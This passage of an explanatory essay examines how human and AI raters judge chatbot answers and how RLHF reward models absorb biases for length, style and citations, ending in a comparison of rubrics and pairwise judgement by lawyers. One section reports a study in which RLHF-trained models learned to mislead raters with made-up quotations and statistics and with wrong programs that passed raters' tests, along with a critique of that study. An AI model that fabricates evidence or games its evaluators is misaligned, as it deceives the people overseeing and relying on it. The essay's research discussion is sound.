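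The comments and the ratings may be compatible. A longer answer with the same density of numbers and names contains more of them in total, so some of the credit for length could be credit for detail. People also differed in how much weight they gave to density, so an average near zero could include some who like it and some who don't. The count includes wrong dates as well as correct ones, so it can't show whether raters reward accurate detail.

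Denser answers didn't gain points, and they didn't lose much more than half a point. This suggests that raters had no general dislike of precision and weren't generally impressed by numbers and names, at least in these fairly short answers (a median of 57 words) from models of late 2023.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations make an answer look well researched, and a reader can check them by opening the source. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how citations relate to votes on a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. Over seven weeks, visitors cast 12,652 votes comparing answers to their own questions.

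The researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to get more votes. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, so an increase of one unit on the study's standardised scale would raise an even chance of winning to about 55%.

They then looked at whether the citations supported the claims next to them. For about 800 conversations, they collected the cited web pages and had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. Human experts checked some of the labels. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Either would raise a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, perhaps partly because there were too few of them to measure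 it.

The simplest explanation is that most visitors didn't open the links and gave credit for citations they hadn't checked. But the numbers are correlations, and models that retrieve more web pages tend to cite more. One model won 63.9% of its comparisons when given a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. Visitors may have liked the fuller answers that came with the extra material. An irrelevant citation also doesn't make the claim beside it false, so voting for that answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

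In a separate test on the general section of the site, Miroyan and colleagues hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. Visitors preferred the version with search for simple factual questions. The researchers attribute this to more precise data, dates and names in its answers. If they are right, visitors liked precision even without citations to draw attention to it. But exact details were only somewhat more common in that version's answers to factual questions (54% against 41%), and the difference could be due to chance.

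Specialists respond differently to citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two sets of comparisons in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*: SciArena, with 12,249 usable comparisons, and ResearchQA, with 169. In both, researchers and people with PhD-level training judged answers to scientific questions and could consult the sources. An answer's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points in SciArena and 6.5 in ResearchQA for each standard deviation by which it had more citations than its rival. Drawing on a wider variety of sources raised its chance by 1.8 points in SciArena and 11.7 in ResearchQA.

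In ResearchQA, the raters also penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the list of references, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. This suggests that they looked at the citations, but not that they checked whether the sources supported the claims, because a reader can spot a citation numbered 7 with no seventh reference without opening any source. The study shows that raters don't always reward more citations, but it doesn't show how often even specialists read the sources.

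The four AI judges that Hou and colleagues tested on the same answers showed no reliable penalty for mismatches. The judges couldn't open the sources, but they were less likely to choose an answer when the words in its reference titles were scrambled or the years were changed. Attaching the wrong web address to each title had much less effect. Wrong past years also reduced an answer's chances of being chosen more than future years did, even though future years are impossible. The judges apparently responded to how the list looked much more than to whether a reader could use it. Adding references doesn't always help with AI judges either. In an earlier test, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that five to seven genuine references at the end of an answer did not make GPT-4o-mini prefer it.

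### Exact numbers as a sign of confidence

Psychologists have found that people often take an exact number as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and his colleagues. In the first, volunteers rated people as more confident when they gave more exact answers to geography questions. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* gives the example of 2,611 miles versus 2,600 miles. In the second experiment, 163 people guessed the prices of goods with help from advisers, who suggested prices such as "$60" or "$63". When choosing advisers for later rounds, they preferred those who had given more exact prices.

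Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, also found that people have more confidence in an estimate when it is given in finer units, so "14 days" might sound more reliable than "two weeks" even though both mean the same.

It is uncertain whether this applies to AI answers, because the effect can depend on who supplies the number. In an experiment in *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013), 112 people learned the shop price of a DVD drive and estimated what the shop had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, they guessed $8.20 below a price of $30 but only $4.70 below a price of $29.75, so the exact price had more influence. When a computer program had supposedly calculated the price as an average across three shops, they guessed $7.60 below $30 and $8.10 below $29.75, and exactness made no reliable difference.

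Zhang and Schwarz explain this by the norms of conversation. Listeners expect a person to give as much detail as is useful and justified, so they read meaning into the choice of $29.75. They don't expect a program that averages prices to choose its level of detail with a listener in mind. A chatbot is also a program, but it writes like a person and adapts its answers to the question, so people might treat its numbers like a person's or like a program's. An experimenter could test this by giving raters the same answer with exact and rounded figures and telling some of them that a person wrote it. PRISM's raters knew that they were talking to AI models, so the near-zero effect of numbers and names there would fit the result for the computer program, but it could have other causes.

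### Accuracy against informativeness

In the price experiments, people didn't know the right answer when they chose whom to trust. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argue that people weigh both the accuracy and the informativeness of an estimate. A wide range is more likely to contain the truth but is less informative.

In one experiment from *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) asked people to compare two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: 140–150 and 50–300. They told participants that the true number was 159, which only the wider range contained, but 90% still preferred 140–150.

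This might look like a preference for a precise error over a vague truth, but 140–150 is the more useful estimate. Its midpoint, 145, misses the true number by 14, while the midpoint of the wide range, 175, misses it by 16. Yaniv and Foster measure accuracy by dividing the error by the precision that the estimate claims:

normalised error = (true value − midpoint) / width of the range

This gives (159 − 145) / 10 = 1.4 for the narrow range and (159 − 175) / 250 = −0.06 for the wide one. The wide range is more accurate by this measure, but the model also counts its lack of information against it, and most people gave that more weight than accuracy.

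The model also implies a penalty for claiming too much precision. An estimate of 120–140 has a normalised error of about 1.5, and 130–132 has one of 14, though their midpoints are almost equally far from the true number, 159. Someone who knows that number should therefore object more strongly to the second estimate. But a rater who doesn't know it can't calculate the error and can see only that 130–132 is more informative.

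Yaniv and Foster also argue that forecasters have an incentive to be more exact than they should be, because listeners can tell at once how informative a forecast is but can judge its accuracy only when the outcome is known. The incentive could be even stronger in preference rating, because a rater who doesn't look up the answer may never learn whether it was right. In the refund example, a rater would credit "30 days" for being informative and wouldn't penalize it for being wrong unless they opened the policy.

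Like a confident tone, precision is a partly reliable cue to accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision gave information about accuracy beyond their confidence ratings. In Yaniv and Foster's later experiments, narrower ranges also went with smaller errors, but the ranges were much too narrow. When 43 people gave ranges that they were supposed to be 95% sure of, only 43% of the ranges contained the right answer. The ranges would typically have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

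Precision is least trustworthy as a cue when the speaker knows little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. People often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, especially on questions they knew little about, apparently because an answer vague enough to be safe would have seemed uninformative. Some could avoid this when "don't know" was an acceptable answer.

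## What do models learn from ratings based on overall impression?

RLHF makes a model more likely to write whatever the reward model scores highly, including anything raters credit without checking. Reward models learn raters' preference for length and formatting. Many earlier ones scored long wrong answers above short right ones, though the best recent ones mostly avoid this. In the main experiment on how RLHF affects people's judgement, RLHF made a model more convincing but no more accurate. That experiment has serious faults, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

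### A toy calculation

Suppose a rater scores each answer to the refund question as

2 × impression + b × correct detail

and chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Answer A, with its warm prose and wrong "30 days", has an impression of 1 and a correct detail of 0. The plainer answer B has 0.5 and 1. All these numbers are invented. The weight b is low if the rater doesn't notice details or doesn't care about them.

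Answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1 + b, so they tie at b = 1. With b = 0.3, A leads by 0.7 points and the rater chooses it 67% of the time. With b = 1.5, B leads by 0.5 points and the rater chooses A 38% of the time.

Suppose a reward model has learned these scores exactly, and a language model that starts out writing A and B equally often is trained to maximise the reward model's score minus β times the distance from its starting point. With the usual measure of distance, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 1, the language model ends up writing A 67% of the time, as often as raters chose it. If β is 0.1, it writes A 99.9% of the time. If β stays at 0.1 but b is 1.5, it writes B more than 99% of the time. A fairly small change in how raters weigh details can therefore switch which answer the model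 almost always writes.

The model might also learn to write a third answer that is both warm and correct, which would score 2 + b and beat the other two. But it will probably improve the impression first. With b = 0.3, getting the detail right adds no more to the score than raising the impression by 0.15. A warm style helps with nearly every prompt, so training on any topic reinforces it, while knowing the 14-day limit helps only with this shop's customers. A model without access to the policy can't reliably improve the detail.

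As with raters under strain, hiring more people doesn't help if they all have the same low b. When each rater has a 67% chance of choosing A, the majority in a group of three chooses it 74% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 chooses it almost every time.

### Length

Length is the easiest part of an overall impression to measure. Researchers had noticed that models write longer answers after RLHF, but had mostly blamed the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) traced the effect to the reward models, whose scores correlated strongly with length. Replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length reproduced most of the improvement RLHF had made to the starting model.

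*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from the same study on where the preference for longer answers comes from. In open preference datasets, the chosen answer was the longer one 56% to 63% of the time, and reward models trained on such data turned this mild tendency into a strong one. The toy calculation shows how training can exaggerate it further. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the longer answer's reward is 0.4 points higher, and a model trained with β = 0.1 would write it 98% of the time.

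Choosing the longer answer 60% of the time isn't necessarily a mistake, since longer answers often contain more useful information, but the recorded choices don't show whether raters chose them for that reason. Reward models can also exaggerate features other than length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models they tested favoured vague answers more than people did, and Hosking and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

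### One wrong word

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models notice small errors. One of its examples has three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. The first correctly says it illustrates quantum superposition. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon. The third repeats this error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

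A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48, the answer with one wrong word 4.47, and the longer wrong answer 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer would have a 50.2% chance of beating the answer with one wrong word and a 45.5% chance of beating the longer one. The wrong word fits the topic, as "Moses" does when it replaces "Noah".

The full test has about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, programming, maths and safety. For the general knowledge questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and one with factual errors, and people checked both. GPT-4o then wrote short, long, and long formatted versions of each answer. The correct answer is longer or more formatted in the easy comparisons, both answers have the same style in the normal ones, and the wrong answer is longer or more formatted in the hard ones.

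Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best overall, a Skywork model, chose the correct answer in 74.7% of normal comparisons but only 46.6% of hard ones, slightly worse than guessing. On the hard comparisons, it was right only 28.4% of the time in maths and 30.7% in programming.

The answers in the hard comparisons differ in more than style, though. The short answers to general questions average 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while the long wrong answers average more than 400. A long answer with one false claim may also contain much correct information that the short one lacks. A developer would still want the reward model to score the correct answer higher, but layout alone doesn't explain its failure to do so.

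Later reward models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes models trained on 26 million selected comparisons, and an experimental version that also used discarded comparisons with their labels reversed. The table below includes both, along with Wang, Donoway and Murfet's results for a reward model trained on ordinary Skywork data, before and after a correction.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
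|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall in the 2024 test | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, 2025, 26 million comparisons | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork, 2025, experimental version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary data, 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary data, 2026, after correction | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

Learning from comparisons therefore doesn't have to make a model favor style, but ordinary preference data still produces that bias. Results also still vary widely between models, with overall RM-Bench scores ranging from 75.4% to 92.8% in a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026). High scores on a public test can partly reflect developers choosing data and methods that do well on it. The best Skywork model is also less reliable on exact requirements. On another test, RewardBench 2, it scored 87.9% on factuality but 67.8% on judging whether an answer followed precise instructions.

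The Skywork team attributes its results mainly to better labels. In one experiment, the team used annotators' judgements of comparisons to select training data. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's average score on several tests rose by 0.4 points, from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had guidelines, information about the task, search engines and strong AI models to consult, it rose by 3.2 points. Guidelines and task information alone produced a gain of 1.1 points, so the 3.2 points don't isolate the benefit of looking things up. Adding 12 million unselected comparisons didn't improve on the model the team had started with.

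For the correction in the last row of the table, Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training comparison would change the reward model's errors on the easy and hard parts of RM-Bench. They changed the weights to make the model worse at the easy part and better at the hard part, and retrained it. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard comparisons but fell slightly on normal ones. The corrected model relied less on style but was no better at recognising wrong answers when the style was the same. Because they chose the weights using RM-Bench, the gain may be smaller on other tests.

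Some evidence suggests that these failures carry over into the models developers train. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different preference datasets, and the chatbots trained with each. Where the reward model did better on hard general questions, the chatbot's results depended less on length and formatting. The reward models' scores on RM-Bench also correlated with the chatbots' performance in maths, programming and safety (0.55), but with so few reward models this could be chance.

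### Training a model against human judgement

Even if a reward model has odd preferences, people might still notice when the model trained with it gives bad answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes people more likely to accept wrong answers.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The raters were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage on the screen. At the reading pace de Langis and colleagues recorded, they could read about a seventh of an average passage in that time.

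In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test inputs. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether they were judging the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues used small open models, Llama 2 7B for the passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs. They trained one version of Llama with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and another with a reward model that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.

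The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of the programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule matched raters' judgements (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as raters matched one another (0.63).

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted: before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted: after RLHF | All judgements that were wrong: before | All judgements that were wrong: after |
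|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair. Across all answers, approval rose by 6.0 points with the specialised reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 for the programs, while correctness barely changed.

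Raters' error rate on the passage questions was already around 42% before training, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. After training it was 58.5%, worse than guessing.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the people judging passages and 90% of those judging programs, so the increase doesn't seem to come from a few gullible people. It doesn't seem to come from less effort either. Raters used the full three minutes for passages written both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

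### How the answers changed

Before RLHF, the model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of figures, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. One rater accepted the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

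Exact figures made the argument look well supported to a rater with no time to find them in the passage. But this is only one example, and Wen and colleagues didn't measure how often figures swayed raters.

The passage results also don't show that raters judged by gist. When raters chose the wrong one of two answers, they got the main point wrong rather than missing a detail in an otherwise correct answer. They accepted the wrong conclusion because the argument for it was consistent and its evidence was plausible.

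The program reward didn't depend on anyone's impression either. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote but fail many of the problem's other tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but the rater accepted the trained model's program and easily found the error in the other. The trained model's wrong programs also had more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so raters found them harder to follow and relied more on their tests. Checking too few details could let wrong programs through even if raters ignored style.

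### Training on correct answers instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards only for correct output, meaning the right answer to a question about a passage or a program that passed every test. Raters then judged responses to 160 of the original 250 questions in each task.

Correctness now increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the original rewards. Raters judging programs also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The rise in false positives therefore depended on the choice of reward and wasn't an inevitable result of the training algorithm.

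For passages, the control rewarded the right choice but gave no credit for the argument. The arguments were often so unconvincing that raters said they were unsure. Raters may therefore have accepted fewer wrong answers partly because the arguments were weaker for every answer, right or wrong. A better control would also have rewarded clear arguments, but only when they supported the correct answer.

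### What the reward model couldn't see

The results for passages have a more basic problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that neither reward model received the passage. Each received only the question, the two possible answers, and the language model's choice and argument. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check it against the passage.

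The model in training also had too little information, because the code cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and in 86% to 89% of cases it wasn't. The model usually couldn't have got the detail right, so b in the toy calculation was close to zero. When they reran the original code with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

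Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the model being trained. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before choosing an answer. After these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Their instructions to the reward model also described marks showing which quotations matched the passage word for word, so invented quotations would have been easier to penalise.

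Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model and instructions with the passages cut short again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from providing the full passage, while the original decline also depended on the older model or its instructions. The researchers didn't test which of the two mattered.

This is a strong objection to treating the passage results as typical of RLHF, but it is incomplete. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training set-ups and didn't ask people to judge the new answers. A model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become harder to spot, so the false positive rate could still have risen.

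Chandna and colleagues have milder doubts about the programming results. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the more reliable of the two, although it has less to do with overall impressions.

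Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of the critique. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source, and they note that cutting texts short is common in training software. The first point is reasonable, since some raters do work under such limits. But their paper didn't mention that the passage was withheld or that texts were cut short, and a rater with three minutes and the passage on screen can still check some things against it, which this reward model couldn't do.

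The experiment is still useful as an extreme case because it suggests what a model learns when the reward can't depend on whether the answer is right. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in real products trained on users' feedback. It is still unknown how large the effect is when paid raters check some claims and miss others.

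### Labels that are wrong at random

The calculations so far assume that raters share a bias, but raters also make random errors. Wu, who ran the experiment with swapped answers, tested the effect of wrong labels in a separate experiment. Wu took comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, reversed the recorded choice in up to half of them, and then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

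The chosen answer's average lead over the rejected one shrank steadily as more labels were reversed, halving at 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. But reward models are usually measured by how often they rank the chosen answer first, and reversing 10% of the labels lowered that rate by only 0.9 points. With 30% reversed, the smaller model's rate was still above 61%.

This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose one answer leads by a point, so that raters choose it 73% of the time. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, the share falls to

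0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% ≈ 59%

which corresponds to a lead of only 0.4 points. The same answer still wins, so accuracy doesn't change if the reward model learns this lead correctly. Random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction, until half of the labels are reversed and nothing is left to learn. A shared bias can change the direction even when no rater clicks the wrong button.

Errors did more damage when concentrated in close comparisons. Wu reversed either the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners or the 30% with the narrowest leads. Reversing the close ones nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. If raters judge by gist, their errors should also cluster in close comparisons where both answers have the same main point, as with the headphones bought 10 days ago. This remains a guess because Wu didn't sort the comparisons by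 meaning.

As the labels became less informative, the reward models' scores also depended more on length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. Reversing half the labels removes all information about what raters want, so this preference for length can't have come from the raters. It presumably comes from the model's earlier training or the way it processes text. Some biases in reward models may therefore not come from human judgement.

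Wu also tested whether a reward model trained with some labels reversed could still pick out good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model chose the one it scored highest. When half of the training labels were reversed, its choices were no better than random. The scores of the chosen answers still rose as the reward model had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only those scores would see what looked like progress.

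The undamaged reward model, which was the standard of quality in this test, had learned from the same human choices. If raters had overlooked a kind of error throughout the dataset, neither reward model would have learned to penalize it. The test therefore measures how much of the raters' signal survives random damage, but it can't detect mistakes that raters share.

### Discounting doubtful comparisons

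If a developer can tell which comparisons are likely to be mistaken, the reward model can learn less from them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a weight w to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w × (r(A) − r(B)))

Most developers in effect use the same weight for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask an AI judge to estimate the probability, D, that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and set

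w = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. When the two answers have equal scores, the second choice changes them only about a twentieth as much as the first.

The estimate depends on both the question and the answer the rater chose, so a rater who avoids the mistake on a misleading question keeps nearly full weight. In the toy calculation with b = 0.3, 67% of raters choose answer A. If the judge gave those choices an 80% probability of bias and choices of B 20%, the initial pull towards B would be about ten times as strong as the pull towards A, and B would win despite having fewer votes.

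Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions psychologists use to reveal biases. In one famous example, people read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these choices, and then used the reward model to train a language model.

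On the larger of two datasets, with about 29,000 questions, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Training with equal weights reduced that to about 1.8%, and training with the discount raised it to 67.6%. When the simulated raters chose each answer equally often, the figures were 47.9% with equal weights and 82.7% with the discount.

These gains are large, but they depend heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with equal weights for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by a point at most for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect cases where the judge consistently gave the reverse of the correct answer, and questions with known answers to choose k and θ.

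No human raters took part, and overlooking a wrong detail is different from misjudging a probability. A judge can spot the error in the Linda problem from the text alone, but the refund answers don't show which time limit is correct. The judge would need the refund policy to discount votes for "30 days", and a developer whose judge had the policy could have it mark the error directly. Without the policy, the judge would have to guess from the style of the answers, and AI judges have their own biases, such as the preference for vague and sycophantic answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

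Discounting people's choices also requires deciding when those choices don't reflect what they want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit preferences risks paternalism, but argue that their method applies only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. That argument is convincing for the Linda problem, which has a provably correct answer, but much weaker for a user who likes the warmer of two correct replies. A judge that treated this choice as a bias would discard a real preference.

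## Is an overall comparison a worse judgement than a scored checklist?

If raters miss wrong details when they judge an answer as a whole, a developer could instead give them a rubric, a list of criteria to score separately and add up. But practising lawyers in one test picked the intended better answer more often when they compared whole answers than when they used rubrics, and they took less than half the time. Much of that gain in accuracy may have come from a preference for longer answers. The researchers also didn't plant any factual errors for the lawyers to find.

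### The case for gist

Fuzzy-trace theory gives one reason to trust an overall judgement. Reyna argues that people rely on gist more as they gain experience in a field. Some biases also grow with experience, but she reports that these departures from textbook rationality are associated with healthier and more adaptive outcomes. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* distinguishes this claim from the more obvious one that experts know more.

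In the refund example, an experienced shop manager might see at once that answer A commits the shop to returns it doesn't accept. A newcomer with a rubric might award points for giving a time limit, being polite and mentioning the receipt, and never consider opened software because no criterion covers it. But a general claim about how experts think doesn't show that their overall ratings of AI answers are more accurate than itemised ones.

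### Comparing instead of scoring

The case for comparison is older than the theory. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that people can tell which of two things has more of some quality more reliably than they can give either one a value. In his model, the quality a person perceives in an item varies around an average. In the simplest version,

P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / (σ√2))

where μA and μB are the two averages, σ is the amount of variation, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's average is one σ above B's, A wins 76% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a curve of nearly the same shape.

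Comparison also removes the effect of differences in strictness. Suppose one teacher gives two essays 3 and 4 out of 5, and a more lenient teacher gives them 4 and 5. Their scores differ, but they agree on which essay is better. Alastair Pollitt developed this idea into a method for marking schoolwork, in which teachers compare pairs and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that comparison can be more reliable than rubrics for complex work such as essays, and less demanding.

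Their review also covers halo effects in rubric scoring, which can leave ten scores with little more information than one. Rubrics can also miss qualities their authors didn't think of, but they give a reason for each score, which someone else can check.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 art experts both score and compare 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more when they compared paintings (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they scored them from 1 to 5 (0.697). The difference remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. But comparisons alone can't show whether the better of two paintings is good, so the researchers fixed the scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

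Their experts judged brushwork, colour and other qualities separately under both methods, so this is evidence for comparing, not for judging overall. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested comparing and judging overall separately. Professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or simply chose the better of two. The same three people judged each translation under all three methods.

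| Method | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| One translation, errors marked | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Two translations, errors marked | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Two translations, overall choice | 0.24 | 0.24 |

These figures are Krippendorff's alphas, so agreement was modest throughout. It was highest when the translators compared translations and also marked individual errors. Choosing the better translation overall cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, but it was less sensitive to subtle differences in quality.

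Translators who saw two translations together were also much more likely to mark an error the same way when it appeared in both. For the pairs shown together, consistency rose from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. This doesn't show that they found more of the shared errors, because a translator who misses an error in both translations also treats both the same. Pairwise comparison may therefore still do little to expose errors common to both answers, as discussed earlier.

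### Fifty-one lawyers

Yang and colleagues compared overall choices with rubrics on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview or analysing a contract. The tasks came from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, which gave points for structure, style and substance and deducted points for faults such as invented facts.

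Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to make them "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The instructions set the same level for all six, so an excellent answer was supposed to be better on each of them. The researchers generated 50 versions at each level for each task, and different lawyers usually saw different versions.

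The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years' experience, with a median of 10. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared all three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in total.

| Measure | Overall comparison | Rubric |
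|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For rubrics, the first row shows how often the scores of two answers matched the intended order, counting a tie as half a match. Guessing would give 50%, so the rubric scores carried little information about that order.

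The rank correlations look much further apart because they pool the lawyers' judgements on each task before ranking the three levels. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels. If each had an independent 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, the majority would match it about 93% of the time. The actual results were close to this, with the pooled comparisons putting a given pair of levels in the right order on 83% to 97% of tasks. Pooling helped the rubrics much less, and they got the order right on 53% to 60% of tasks. The 12.7-point gap in the first row better shows how much one lawyer's judgement improves with the switch from rubrics to comparisons.

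The comparisons may have been quick partly because the lawyers skimmed. Comparing three answers in pairs takes three comparisons, or about six minutes at the median speed. At the reading pace that de Langis and colleagues recorded, a person could read roughly 1,000 words in that time, yet in half of the comparisons one answer was longer than the other by about 600 words or more.

### Why the rubrics did badly

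When Yang and colleagues compared answers' scores on individual rubric criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers scored higher than intermediate ones on a criterion 14.1% of the time and lower 10.5% of the time. Scores weren't bunched at the top, and removing the deductions made little difference.

One explanation is that the rubrics missed qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but find hard to list, such as persuasive force. Another is that the rubrics measured something the instructions to Claude had barely changed. If a criterion gives a point for mentioning a filing deadline, an intermediate memo can get it as easily as an excellent one. Yang and colleagues checked 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and matched 80% of them to the six qualities, but mostly to completeness.

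The intended order is also not an independent measure of quality. In an initial check, GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two adjacent levels only 67% to 69% of the time. The researchers chose a fairly subtle difference so that the comparison wouldn't be too easy. If two memos contain the same required points, equal rubric scores are correct for those points.

This limits what the experiment can show about wrong details. It didn't include pairs of memos that were identical except for a wrong deadline in one. A lawyer who preferred the deeper analysis and overlooked a wrong date in it would have counted as a success. For the refund question, the result suggests that overall comparison is good at recognising a fuller answer, but it doesn't show whether raters would catch "30 days".

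### The longer answer

The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. Someone who always chose the longer answer would therefore have been right much more often than the lawyers were, so the lawyers can't simply have been choosing by length. But length could still have influenced them.

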